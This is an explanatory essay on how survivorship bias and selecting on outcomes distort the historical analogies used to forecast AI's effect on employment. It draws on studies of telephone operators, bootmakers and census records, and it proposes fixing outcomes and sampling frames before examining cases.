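# Survivorship Bias in the Historical Examples Used to Forecast AI's Effect on Jobs

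## Why remembered examples mislead forecasts about AI and jobs

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough, or stayed famous enough, to be seen. It affects forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and employment because they rely heavily on history, often on just the one or two well-known cases of machines taking over people's work that come to mind.

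Two historical examples represent opposite forecasts about AI and jobs. Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s, and the number of bank tellers rose anyway. Engines took over the pulling and carrying that horses did, no new work for horses appeared, and most horses disappeared from farms and streets.

Commentators were using history this way throughout 2026. Lichtenberg's *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (2026) describes a report in which Bank of America's economists responded to fears of mass unemployment by citing cash machines, word processors and the Excel spreadsheet. It also cites Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat, who credits Clarence Birdseye's flash-frozen food of the 1920s with cutting farm labour from 30–40% of the US workforce to 2–5%, and adds that the economy came out ahead. Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, recalled that economists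 in 1969 expected computers to eliminate all management roles; his bank now employs roughly 20,000 managers. An investor quoted by Fortune (2026) cited farm machinery, electrification and the spreadsheet. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an American free-market think tank, argued that the car hurt the makers of buggy whips and bridles, but that somebody still had to make the leather for car seats.

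Lee attributes the collapse of farm employment to frozen food and the investor attributes it to machinery, so one event is used as two precedents. The leather story describes what happened to the industry but not to the whip makers. Moynihan's 1969 forecast is a good anecdote because it failed. The optimists may still be right, but nobody could work out from their examples how often things go well.

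### Jobs, occupations and the people in them

Part of the confusion is between tasks and jobs. The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO, 2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. A task is one piece of the work in a job, such as counting out banknotes or checking an invoice. Machines usually take over tasks, and whether the job disappears too depends on what else it contains.

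Displacement is work that a technology takes from people. Reinstatement is new work for people that the technology creates or that follows it. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) builds an economic model around the two. In the model, automation always lowers labour's share of the value an economy produces, but it need not lower employment, because new tasks can offset the loss.

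Even when new jobs make up for the number lost, they may not help the people who lost their work. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, studies the American telephone operators whose jobs mechanical switching mostly eliminated. Later cohorts of young women were as likely to have work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew. Women already working as operators fared worse. A decade later, they were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. A writer can therefore use the operators to support either side of the argument, depending on which group the writer follows.

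### Two errors of selection

The standard measurement of survivorship bias comes from finance. A mutual fund pools many people's savings and invests them, and funds that disappear tend to do so because they performed badly. Averaging the returns of only the funds still open today therefore leaves out many of the worst. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) instead listed all the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and followed each one forward. When a fund merged into another, they calculated its return from the terms of the merger. In principle, the same method is easy to apply to work. A researcher would list the occupations that existed before a technology arrived and follow every one, including those that were absorbed into other occupations or disappeared.

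Survivorship bias is one form of a wider error, selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they ended. Cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often that ending occurs. For example, ten celebrated recoveries, however well documented, can't be used to estimate how often recovery happens.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, explains how this damages claims about causes. In its opening example, scholars wanted to explain why some poor countries had grown so fast. They studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments kept tight control over labour, and concluded that controlling labour helps growth. Geddes scored labour repression on a four-point scale in a much larger set of developing countries. Repression statistically accounted for 56% of the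 variation in growth among the East Asian countries, but only 7% in the larger set, where more repression went with slightly slower growth.

The East Asian result is more instructive for job forecasts. A specialist on the region may choose countries without considering their growth. But East Asia grew faster than the rest of the developing world, so choosing by region amounted to choosing by growth. Someone who collects stories about technology and work can make the same mistake without considering how the cases turned out, by picking famous or well-documented ones, if those tend to have the same kind of outcome.

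The two errors overlap but are not identical. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, Waldner and Smith point out that a data set of all countries can mislead, even though nobody chose which ones to include, if the thing under study helped determine which countries exist. They examined the claim that oil keeps autocrats in power and argued that oil had affected which sovereign states emerged on the Arabian Peninsula. After correcting for that, they found that oil's effect on autocrats' survival was negligible. A complete list of today's occupations has the same problem, because technology helped determine which occupations survived.

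Geddes thought selected cases were ideal for working out how something happens and for suggesting causes, and inadequate only for testing those causes. The bank teller example seems best used the same way. It can show how a machine might raise demand for an occupation, but not how many occupations this has happened to.

### The remembered share

A little arithmetic shows how large the distortion can get. Call one technology meeting one occupation in one place and period a case, and suppose that a share *p* of all past cases ended well for workers. People remember a case that ended well with probability *a*, and a case that ended badly with probability *b*. Out of *N* cases, *Np* ended well and people remember *Npa* of them; *N*(1 − *p*) ended badly and people remember *N*(1 − *p*)*b*. The number *N* cancels, and the share of good endings among the remembered cases is

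*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

In an invented example, 40 of 100 cases ended well (*p* = 0.4), and people remember good endings with probability *a* = 0.5 and bad ones with probability *b* = 0.1. They remember 20 good endings and 6 bad ones, so 77% of the cases they remember ended well. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that bad endings are easier to remember, people remember 4 good endings and 30 bad ones, and the share falls to 12%. A writer relying on remembered cases would conclude that technology usually worked out in the first scenario and seldom did in the second, even though the 100 cases are the same and every example is accurate.

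The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of a good ending among remembered cases equal the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*, so the size of the error depends only on how much more memorable one ending is than the other. With the same invented ratio of five to one, if remembered cases split evenly between good and bad endings, the true share of good endings is one in six if good endings are more memorable and five in six if bad endings are.

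Because *N* cancels, ten examples recalled in the same lopsided way are as biased as two, and probably more persuasive. Anyone who knew *a* and *b* could easily correct the share, but estimating them requires a list that includes the forgotten cases, and a person with that list could calculate *p* directly. The formula is also simpler than real memory. It includes only two kinds of ending and no other influence on fame, although size, violence and a good storyteller surely matter too.

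### Where cases drop out

Some occupations disappear before anyone counts them properly. Hand spinning is a major British example. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023), a review of how people use history in debates about automation, cites an estimate that hand spinning employed up to 10% of the British population in 1770. Machines eliminated it, little new work replaced it, and the job loss lasted at least into the 1830s. Comprehensive information on occupations is scarce before the middle of the nineteenth century, so studies that start when good data become available leave out the spinners.

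Workers who leave the labour force also disappear from the figures. The spinners were mostly women. The economic historian J. H. Clapham wrote in 1926 that the loss was severe only for some "widows and others who had lived by spinning", but Schneider and Vipond note that he gave no evidence for this. Many later writers on living standards during industrialisation focused on unemployment among men.

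Omitting failed technologies causes an error in the other direction. Several power sources competed in early cars before the petrol engine won. Machines that never caught on displaced hardly anybody, so a history that includes only successful ones will overstate how much disruption to expect from a new invention when it first appears.

National employment can recover while a town that lost its industry does not, and the national total hides the town's loss. A story can also end at a date that suits its conclusion. Geddes gives the example of Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile, which ended in 1961. Inflation had fallen from 84% in 1955 to 10% in 1961, and Hirschman concluded that rival groups would eventually see that pushing prices up was futile. Figures for the years up to 1972 showed no sign that they had. The bank teller story also depends on the year in which the count of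 tellers ends.

### History in books and policy reports

Schneider and Vipond found much the same habit in books, which are more considered than the bankers' interview anecdotes. They name six on automation, published between 2014 and 2021, that include a historical chapter, usually straight after the introduction. The typical chapter covers two thousand years. In this account, poverty is the norm until British inventors bring sweeping change in the late 1700s. Some workers lose their jobs, new jobs appear, and by the mid-nineteenth century most people are better off. The chapter ends there, without examining how the adjustment went or the lasting harm to workers, families and places.

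Policy reports gave history even less space. The Future of Work Commission (2017), an independent British inquiry convened by Tom Watson, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, said the past is almost always the best guide to the future, but covered technological and economic history since the seventeenth century in three short paragraphs. According to Civil Service World, it concluded that automation and AI "will create as many jobs as they destroy", given the right policies. Schneider and Vipond add that the World Economic Forum wrote at length about a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" but took little notice of the earlier ones.

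They also single out a sentence the OECD used to support its view that a large fall in employment was unlikely: "Historically, the net effects of major technological revolutions on employment have been positive". The sentence is more cautious in context. The OECD's *The future of work* (2019) acknowledges that nobody can know exactly what is coming, that experts disagree about the speed of change, and that some industries and regions may see net losses. It also relies on a separate estimate that 14% of existing jobs are at risk of complete automation.

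Schneider and Vipond agree with the OECD that over two centuries the economy as a whole created more jobs than it lost. They object that this total has been used to answer questions about who lost work, for how long, and whether the same people got the new jobs. One study they cite found that mechanisation in British bootmaking eliminated about 150,000 jobs and created 142,000, but that existing workers did not move into the new ones. The net loss of about 8,000 jobs does not show this displacement.

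Schneider and Vipond's review is also selective, because they chose which books and reports to discuss and did not count how many works on the subject treat history well or badly. Their strongest examples of harm, the spinners, bootmakers and operators, come from research on job loss, so they are not a random sample either. The review does include findings on the other side, such as a study of nineteenth-century France in which areas with more steam engines had more and better-paid jobs. But it does not provide a base rate, the share of all cases that had a given outcome.

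### The distant past or the recent past

Schneider and Vipond argue that forecasters looking for better examples should go back to the First Industrial Revolution, roughly 1750 to 1850. It may have displaced labour on a scale unmatched since, and large changes are rare, so the last few decades might not contain one. Its machines replaced muscle and dexterity much as AI developers now hope to replace thinking, whereas early digital technology, in their reading, mostly helped workers without replacing them. Its effects have also had time to play out, while those of recent inventions are unfinished and hard to separate from the effects of global trade and offshoring. They imagine an economist in 1750 who has excellent data on the preceding decades and today's statistical tools, but still misses what is about to happen. In an interview with OsloMet, his university, Schneider said the period "might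 be a good analogue for the present and next 30 years".

The opposing view is that recent cases share more conditions with the present. Schneider and Vipond themselves note that when a case is recent, a researcher can expect many unmeasured conditions to have stayed the same. Laws, schooling, welfare payments and the kinds of work people do all differ enormously between 1800 and now. In *The future of work and how we can change it*, Brinkley used British trends from the past 20 years as a rough guide to the next 20 and found, for instance, that the share of non-permanent work had barely changed.

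Brinkley's method is sensible if the next 20 years resemble the last 20, which is the point in dispute. Evidence from a calm period doesn't show how an economy responds to a large shock. On the other hand, those who argue for using 1750 to 1850 assume that AI will be a shock of that size, mostly on the basis of technologists' own claims.

Survivorship bias affects both old and recent examples. We know how the old cases turned out, but their records are sparse, especially for the people who lost most. Recent cases are well documented, but their outcomes aren't known yet. The worst approach would be to choose a period after seeing which one gives the more agreeable answer, because that selects on the outcome, just as choosing occupations by how they fared does.

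## Deciding what counts as a case and as an outcome

Before judging an episode, a researcher has to set limits on the period, technology, occupation and place, and each limit can be broad or narrow. The researcher also has to decide how long the follow-up should be and whose outcome to measure. It could be that of incumbents, who already hold the jobs when the machine arrives, or of entrants, who would have started out in the occupation afterwards. It could also be the total for the occupation, the town or the country.

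Two detailed studies show how much the choice of case and outcome matters, and they seem at first to contradict each other. Automation hurt American telephone operators already in the job more than it hurt the next generation. Among English bootmakers, men already in the trade mostly stayed, while young men stopped joining.

### The telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross defined their technology narrowly, as mechanical switching, which let callers connect themselves by dialing, without an operator plugging wires into a switchboard. If they had chosen "the telephone" instead, the women who worked as operators would be an example of job creation, because the telephone created their occupation.

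The start date also had to be chosen carefully. Inventors had refined a working mechanical system by the early 1890s, but only a handful of small companies adopted it over the next 25 years. AT&T, which ran most of the network, began recommending it for large cities in 1917. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used a separate start date for each city, the date it first changed over to dial. Each changeover took a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation. They found the dates in a 1937 company list and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers.

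Similar cities often switched to dial telephone service years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, got it in March 1939. Researchers could therefore compare cities that had dial service with cities that did not yet have it. The main sample contains 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 switched before the 1940 census. Bigger cities switched one exchange at a time, so the date of the switch is harder to define.

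To measure what happened to entrants, Feigenbaum and Gross compared successive cohorts. In each census from 1910 to 1940 they took the white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 in every city, the group that filled most operator jobs, and worked out what share had jobs and which ones. They were different women each time. If *A* is the average in cities that changed over and *B* the average in cities that did not, the estimated effect is

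(*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before).

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once. The analysis also allows for different trends in larger and smaller cities, because AT&T automated the larger ones sooner.

The number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. The lost jobs were nearly 2% of the group's employment at any one time, but a much larger share of women worked as operators at some point, because up to 40% of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 13.7% of white, American-born women born around 1900 held the job at some point between 1910 and 1940.

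Even so, the share of young women in work barely changed, rising by 0.03 of a percentage point. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 points. Most of that fall was offset by a rise of 0.52 points in the share working as typists and secretaries and 0.81 in the share in restaurant work. Women aged 16 to 20 ended up in occupations that typically paid about 2% less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that these women had pushed other groups out of office and restaurant work.

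The finding of no change has a standard error of 0.43 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The operator jobs that disappeared had employed 0.66% of all young women in the group, including those without work. The estimate therefore does not quite rule out, at the usual 95% level, that every lost job left one more young woman without work, though the growth in secretarial and restaurant jobs makes that unlikely.

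Incumbents were harder to study because Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women ten years later, and most women changed their surnames when they married. They used FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people attach census records to their relatives' pages, to follow 16,253 of the 96,183 operators identified in 1920 and 11,220 of the 61,110 identified in 1930, about 17% altogether. This sample has its own survivorship problem, since a woman appears in it only if somebody, often a descendant, later researched her. They gave extra weight to linked women who resembled the missing ones, and found that the arrival of dial service made no difference to a woman's chances of appearing in the sample.

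They then matched operators with other working women of similar age, race and family situation in the same neighbourhood. Only 41% of all the women in the sample, operators or not, still had paid work ten years later, so someone who followed only the displaced operators could easily have blamed the machines for every departure. The estimated effect of the changeover was about 4 percentage points for all ages and 7 for women who had been over 25.

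Former operators who kept working were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry and about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. The typical pay of their occupations was about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Few found other jobs in the telephone company or on private switchboards.

### The English bootmakers

Bootmaking was England's fifth-largest occupation in 1851, with about 220,000 workers, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy boot leather, and factories gradually took over work that craftsmen had done by hand. In 1911 England still had about 213,000 bootmakers. A researcher who took "bootmaker" as the case would record a fall of 3% in sixty years and might reasonably conclude that mechanisation had done the workers little harm.

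Hillary Vipond, who co-wrote the review of automation history discussed earlier, chose a narrower unit. The digitised British census puts every bootmaker under one code, 663, but it also keeps the words householders gave as their occupation. The Economic History Society's *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* illustrates how those words separate cordwainers (traditional shoemakers) from binders, who stitched the upper parts of boots together, and from newer workers such as riveters.

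The blog post *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reproduces the abstract of the latest version of Vipond's paper. Between 1851 and 1911, 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Bootmakers already in the trade rarely lost their work. The old trades shrank because young men stopped entering them, and Vipond argues that slow adoption and persistent demand protected the men already there.

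Earlier versions had slightly different counts and a rather different emphasis. *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond 2020) gave preliminary estimates of about 110,000 men displaced and 30,000 women made unemployed. The draft that Schneider and Vipond cite in their review put both the losses and the gains about 2,000 lower than the latest version does. They write that existing workers did not move into the new jobs. This is compatible with the latest finding, because a cordwainer who kept making boots by hand until he retired never moved into a factory but did not lose his job. Most readers of the review would probably have assumed that such workers became unemployed.

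The choice of location also affects the result. Northamptonshire and Leicestershire gained nearly half of the jobs in the new occupations, Platypus Economics reports, while the old jobs had been spread across the country. Vipond (2020) estimated that each of the two counties gained more than 30,000 bootmakers. Nearly every county in England lost 90% of its binders, who had done the stitching that the sewing machine took over. A binder who wanted one of the new machinist jobs would often have had to move a long way. A local study could therefore find a boom or a collapse, depending on the town, and binders may have fared much worse than bootmakers as a whole.

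Workers who were "rarely displaced" may still have been harmed. Victorian censuses recorded occupations but not wages, so they don't distinguish a shoemaker who prospered from one who kept his trade while factory boots pushed down his prices.

### Start and end dates

American shoemakers are a useful comparison because many of them faced one of the same machines. In 1858 Lyman Blake invented a machine that sewed soles to shoes, and the businessman Gordon McKay bought the patent and leased the machines out. In the doctoral dissertation *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, Cockriel (2024) studied what happened to shoemakers after factories began using the machine in 1861. A low-skilled worker using it could sew soles 60 times faster than a craftsman working by hand.

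The table uses his figures for employment in boot and shoe manufacturing, together with Feigenbaum and Gross's census counts of operators in the telephone industry.

| Workers counted | Years | Change in number |
|---|---|---|
| US telephone operators | 1910–1940 | +109% |
| US telephone operators | 1920–1940 | +13% |
| US telephone operators | 1930–1940 | −16% |
| US boot and shoe workers | 1860–1870 | −29% |
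| US boot and shoe workers | 1870–1880 | +33% |
| US boot and shoe workers | 1860–1880 | −6% |

America had more telephone operators after two decades of automation than before, and people say much the same about bank tellers. The telephone network was growing, 40% of the Bell system's telephones still had no dial in 1940, and companies still needed people for long-distance and information calls. But the operators were older, and the number who were young, white and American-born fell from about 92,000 in 1920 to about 42,000 in 1940.

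A study of the shoe industry would find severe job losses if it ended in 1870 but a near-complete recovery if it ended in 1880. Even that recovery looks weak beside the rest of American manufacturing, where employment more than doubled from 1860 to 1880.

The start date also affects the estimate. In the 1850s, before the machine arrived, shoemakers were already leaving the trade faster in the counties that would later face the most competition from it than elsewhere. Cockriel traced this to Massachusetts, where workshops had divided the work into separate tasks, and the earlier trend disappears when he excludes that state. Attributing all the departures after 1861 to the machine would therefore exaggerate its effect somewhat.

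Short follow-ups raise a different problem. For a 1933 report, the US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back at the telephone company and 33 had jobs in other industries, which presumably leaves 27 without work. Some of those women would have stopped working anyway, and the survey had no comparison group, so this much larger loss can't be compared directly with the 4-point effect after ten years.

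### Why the loss fell on different people

The two main studies contradict each other partly because they measure different outcomes. The young men in Vipond's study lost access to a trade. By that measure the young American women lost too, since at least half of the operator jobs for women their age disappeared. Feigenbaum and Gross reached a more favorable conclusion about entrants because they measured whether young women had any job. Platypus Economics reports that the next generation of English workers increasingly took up the new occupations, so the outcomes for entrants may have been fairly similar in the two countries.

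The disagreement about incumbents is real, and the most obvious explanation is how quickly the jobs disappeared. England lost 152,000 of roughly 220,000 artisanal jobs over sixty years, an average decline of about 1.9% a year. If a working life lasts forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of them retire each year, so a trade can shrink at the English pace without anyone losing a job if few young people join. The decline was faster than average in some periods, and the binders' jobs clearly disappeared much more quickly.

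The Bell network did not finish converting to dial until 1978, so nationally the change was about as slow as the mechanisation of English bootmaking. But for an operator, the changeover in her own city mattered more, and it happened on a single day. AT&T or one of its subsidiaries was usually the only telephone company in town, so she had no rival to take her skills to.

Retirement and resignation might still have absorbed much of the loss. If 40% of operators left each year and a company replaced none of them, it would have 36% of its staff after two years and 22% after three. Dial service required a cut of roughly that size, and companies had two or three years to prepare. But resignations were not spread evenly across ages. In cities without a changeover, operators aged 16 to 20 were 17 points more likely than their matched neighbours to be operators ten years later. For women over 25,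 who had made a career of the job and lost the most, the gap was 40 points.

Age alone does not explain the pattern, because older English bootmakers fared fairly well. A craftsman could keep his own workshop or turn to repairs after factories had taken over most production, but a telephone operator could not work independently once the switchboard was gone. Cockriel points out that the American census could still list a man as a shoemaker after he had stopped making shoes and only repaired them.

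The American shoemakers fit the speed explanation. By 1871, ten years after factories started using McKay's machines, the machines were making about 40% of American shoes. Cockriel ranked counties by how cheaply factories with the machine could ship shoes to them. Between 1860 and 1870, about 54% of shoemakers in the least accessible counties left the trade, compared with almost 70% in the most accessible. His introduction gives a wider gap of 23 points. Among shoemakers who reported more than $100 of property, those in the most accessible counties had 16% less in 1870 than they otherwise would have, a loss equal to 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages.

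The shoemakers' sons did badly as well. In the 1850s, 29% of shoemakers' working children were in their fathers' trade ten years later, compared with only 15% in the 1860s. In the hardest-hit counties, the sons entered lower-paid occupations, and some were still in them in 1900. Cockriel estimates total losses of $39 million for the shoemakers and $27 million for their children, together about as much as the machine saved in production costs. The new factory jobs went largely to younger people from poorer and less literate families, who benefited from the same machine.

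England had the same sole-sewing machine early on. British History Online's *The City of Leicester* repeats a report that a Leicester firm introduced it in about 1858. The two countries could therefore get the machine at nearly the same time but adopted it at different speeds. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the pace was important because it let older workers finish their careers, which a much faster change driven by AI might not.

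Her other explanation, persistent demand, is harder to accept as sufficient. American demand for shoes was strong too. Massachusetts made 93% more shoes in 1870 than in 1860, at factory prices 37% lower, with 25% fewer workers. Output per worker had risen to about 2.6 times its 1860 level, outpacing the growth in demand.

The demand that replaced the lost operator jobs came from outside the telephone industry. Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they introduced dial service, so cheaper calls did not create the new jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in that city. But young women's employment did fall after the changeover in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, and in cities where the Great Depression struck hardest. The reassuring result for entrants is an average across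 cities, and a study of only one of those cities would have found the opposite.

These three cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of speed. The operators had one dominant employer, the English bootmakers worked in many small shops, and the American shoemakers lived through a civil war. Cockriel's comparison of counties is the best evidence that the intensity of competition mattered, because the machine and the decade were the same in every county.

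### Outcomes to fix in advance

Before looking at how any case turned out, a researcher should write down:

- the particular machine, the task it takes over, and the date it came into use in the place under study;
- the occupation, at the finest level of detail the records allow, and the wider group of jobs that might absorb its workers;
- for incumbents, the share still in the occupation after ten years, the share with any paid work, and their pay or property where records exist, with older and younger workers counted separately;
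- for entrants, the number joining the occupation and, as a separate outcome, the share of their age group with any job and what those jobs paid;
- the number of people in the occupation, nationally and in each place, after ten, twenty and forty years, reporting all three;
- the comparison group for each of these outcomes, such as similar workers nearby or the same occupation in places the machine had not reached.

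## Finding records of occupations that have disappeared

Choosing the outcomes in advance is of little use without a sampling frame, a complete list of occupations from which to draw cases. The list can include occupations that died out only if someone compiled it while people still did the work, or left enough material to rebuild it. No single record provides such a list for the whole period since 1750. The United States and Britain have several partial records, which omit occupations in different ways.

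### Census records

In the United States the most convenient source is IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that distributes individual census records, with samples from 1850 onwards. Every twentieth-century census classified occupations differently, so IPUMS gives each worker a harmonised code based on the categories the Census Bureau used in 1950. IPUMS's *OCC1950* describes two ways of assigning these codes. For the samples before 1940 that Minnesota created, coders started from the words the census-takers had written down. For other samples, they converted the code each person already had. The written descriptions are a much better source, because nobody can separate two trades that an old code combined.

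The Census Bureau also published national totals. Its statistician Alba Edwards compiled a series for 1870 to 1940. The Bureau's *Occupational Trends in the United States 1900 to 1950* adjusted his figures to the 1950 definitions, and its *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* and the detailed tables that follow it cover 1900 to 1970. These tables are quick to use, but they have no data on towns or individuals, and they contain errors from the original counts. Census-takers counted too many farm workers in 1910 and too few in 1920. Other researchers' corrections differed substantially from Edwards's, and the Bureau kept his because it found no convincing reason to prefer another. A study of farm displacement from 1910 to 1920 would partly measure these counting errors.

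The Integrated Census Microdata project (I-CeM) digitised about 160 million individual records from the British censuses of 1851 to 1911, except 1871. In 1851, census clerks sorted hundreds of thousands of different descriptions of people's work into about 800 categories. Vipond, who used the original descriptions to study the bootmakers, writes for the Economic History Society that they yield about 15,000 categories across all industries. The descriptions can also help to separate the causes of an occupation's decline. Watchmaking, for example, declined with little sign of mechanisation while the number of watch and clock dealers rose.

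Her method has a drawback for studying the complete disappearance of occupations. It keeps only the tasks that together account for at least 95% of the people in each industry, so it probably leaves out a trade that is down to its last few practitioners.

In *Organizational Practices and Technology Adoption*, Kastis and Vipond (2024) applied the same approach to English tailors, who all share one code. They sorted the tailors into sewing machinists, specialists such as pressers, and generalists, who wrote nothing more specific than "tailor". In 1851 more than 99% were generalists. Among native tailors, the share of machinists rose from just under 1% in 1881 to over 10% in 1911. Part of the change came from Jewish tailors who had fled the Russian Empire and divided the work more finely. Kastis and Vipond estimate that the refugees' arrival cut the share of generalists among native tailors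 by half a percentage point between 1881 and 1901, and raised the shares of machinists and specialists by a quarter of a point each. The classification is imperfect because a machinist who wrote only "tailor" counts as a generalist.

### How an occupation drops out of the record

Detail about occupations is first lost in the census office, where clerks have to reduce people's descriptions of their work to a manageable number of codes. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, trace this process in the United States. Before the 1910 census, the Bureau compiled a list of about 13,000 job titles and gave it to its enumerators, warning them that it was far from complete. Edwards then grouped the answers into 428 occupations. The 1950 census had 269, and a series with consistent categories from 1910 to 2000 can keep only about 230. On average, each of those 230 would have to cover more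 than 50 of the titles on the 1910 list.

When an occupation shrinks, statisticians may stop counting it separately. The census did this with the clerks who sorted letters on moving trains, counting them together with express messengers, who looked after parcels on the railways. Telegraph operators declined in number over the same years but kept their own category. The figures in the table come from the Census Bureau's series to 1970, which gives the 1960 results under two sets of codes.

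| Census | Express messengers and railway mail clerks | Telegraph operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 1930 | 26,000 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 23,000 | 42,000 |
| 1950 | 19,000 | 36,000 |
| 1960, under the 1960 codes | 7,000 | 21,000 |
| 1960, under the 1970 codes | no figure | 21,000 |
| 1970 | no figure | 13,000 |

The number of express messengers and railway mail clerks fell from 26,000 to 7,000 by 1960, but this decline is visible only in the older occupation codes. The 1970 codes have no figure for them even in 1960, so they must have been moved into another category. A researcher who used only the later codes would wrongly conclude that the job had disappeared by 1960, and one who studied the category that absorbed it would probably notice no loss.

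Two censuses of the same country can also drop an occupation at different times. Blacksmiths made rakes, ploughs and wagon parts until factories could make them far more efficiently, and then the smiths turned to repairs or closed their shops. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) note in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* that by the end of the century the manufacturing census had stopped counting blacksmithing because so little was left. The population census, which counted people rather than workshops, still recorded about 20,000 blacksmiths in 1960 and 10,000 in 1970.

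Harmonised codes then remove more detail, because they fit every year's jobs into one year's list of occupations. The 1950 list, *OCC95US*, has separate codes for professors of agricultural science, biology, chemistry, economics, engineering, geology, mathematics, medicine and physics. But Atack and colleagues had to put "machine hand", the most common job title in a government study of factories and workshops in the 1890s, under a general code for semi-skilled workers. An occupation that had almost vanished by 1950 was unlikely to get its own code. The list also has no code for later occupations such as computer specialists.

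Censuses left out some work entirely. The 1850 American census asked for the occupations of men and older boys but not women, and neither it nor the 1860 census recorded the occupations of enslaved people. Later censuses recorded people with one regular job more reliably than people who combined several kinds of casual work. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) points out that part-time workers are less visible, and that their families can absorb them when they lose work, which hides their unemployment too.

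Even a perfect record can begin too late, as the detailed British censuses did for the hand spinners.

### Lists of job titles and job advertisements

Researchers can also find lost occupations by comparing old lists of job titles. The US census published indexes of titles for 1910, 1940 and 1950, among other years. The Department of Labor issued the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1939 and revised it several times, and the British Ministry of Labour published a dictionary of occupational terms in 1927. A researcher can take an early list, cross out every title that appears in a later one, and look up the rest in the census.

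The remaining titles are only leads, because some of the occupations will have been renamed. Surviving titles are not reliable evidence either. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019) note in *The Evolution of Work in the United States* that the editors of the *Dictionary* did not re-examine every occupation when they updated it, so old descriptions could stay in print after the work had changed.

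Atalay and colleagues used newspaper job advertisements because they wanted a source that employers updated continuously. They extracted 7.8 million advertisements published between 1950 and 2000 in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*, and released yearly data by occupation and job title. They found that many titles appeared and disappeared within a single official occupation, and that 88% of the overall change in the kinds of tasks employers mentioned took place within job titles, rather than through some titles growing and others shrinking. An occupation can therefore keep its name while losing much of its old work, which a count of surviving titles would miss.

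The job titles are more dependable than the official codes attached to them. The team used software to match each title to a code, and tested it on recent online advertisements whose codes were already known. It chose the same code 36% of the time, which is good with 840 codes to choose from but too inaccurate for following one small occupation. Advertisements also don't show how many people have a job. A trade that has stopped recruiting disappears from the newspapers while its older members are still at work, as may have happened with the old English bootmaking trades.

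| Record | Years | Unit | Categories | Access | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census, IPUMS | 1850 onwards | person | 1950 codes, about 230 to 270 | free online | detail inside each code |
| US national totals, Census Bureau | 1870–1940 and 1900–1970 | occupation | several hundred | published tables | places, individuals, occupations without a line |
| British census, I-CeM | 1851–1911, except 1871 | person | about 800 codes, or about 15,000 from the original words | UK Data Service | everything before 1851, very rare trades |
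| English tailors, Kastis and Vipond | 1851–1911 | person, compared by district | 3 | built from I-CeM | tasks that tailors did not write down |
| US job advertisements, Atalay and colleagues | 1950–2000 | occupation or job title, by year | 840 codes, and individual titles | free online | unadvertised jobs, most newspapers |
| US census indexes and job dictionaries | 1910 onwards, at intervals | job title | about 13,000 in 1910 | printed volumes | numbers of workers |

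### The Hand and Machine Labor study

One American record of disappearing work began in 1894, when Congress asked Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, to compare production by hand and by machine, noting that the men who knew the old methods were "fast passing away". Wright's staff took five years and published almost 1,600 pages describing 672 pairs, each a particular article made once by hand and once by machine. Of these pairs, 626 were manufactured goods, and the others came from farming, mining and transport.

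Government agents began in modern factories. They used the firms' books and payrolls, and what foremen knew, to list every step in making an article, with the workers' job titles, their tools, any steam or water power, and the time taken. Then they looked for somebody who made the same thing by hand. For about a quarter of the manufactured goods, they found hand producers still at work in the 1890s, often in the countryside. Otherwise they "had to hunt for employers or workmen" who had once done the job, or rely on old records, one of them from 1813. On average, the information about hand production was 27 years older than the information about factory production.

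The staff aimed to collect two accounts of each method and printed the more complete one. They adjusted the times to a common quantity, such as 100 pairs of shoes, and matched each hand step to the corresponding factory steps. One type of men's laced shoe took 72 steps by hand and 173 in the factory, 80 of which used steam power. The shoemaker spent 54 minutes per pair carving lasts, the wooden forms around which he built a customer's shoes. The factory bought standard lasts from a specialist supplier, so the comparison leaves out the work of making them by machine.

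Wright could not summarise his results, because the calculations were beyond the methods of the time. Economic historians did so only after computers made it practical to digitise the two volumes. Atack and colleagues (2019) analysed 610 of the manufactured goods and found that machine production took on average about a seventh of the labour time of hand production. Only 4% of hand tasks disappeared completely, about two-thirds had a single equivalent in the factory, and the rest were split up or combined. A third of factory tasks were new, including tending steam engines, supervising, inspecting and packing.

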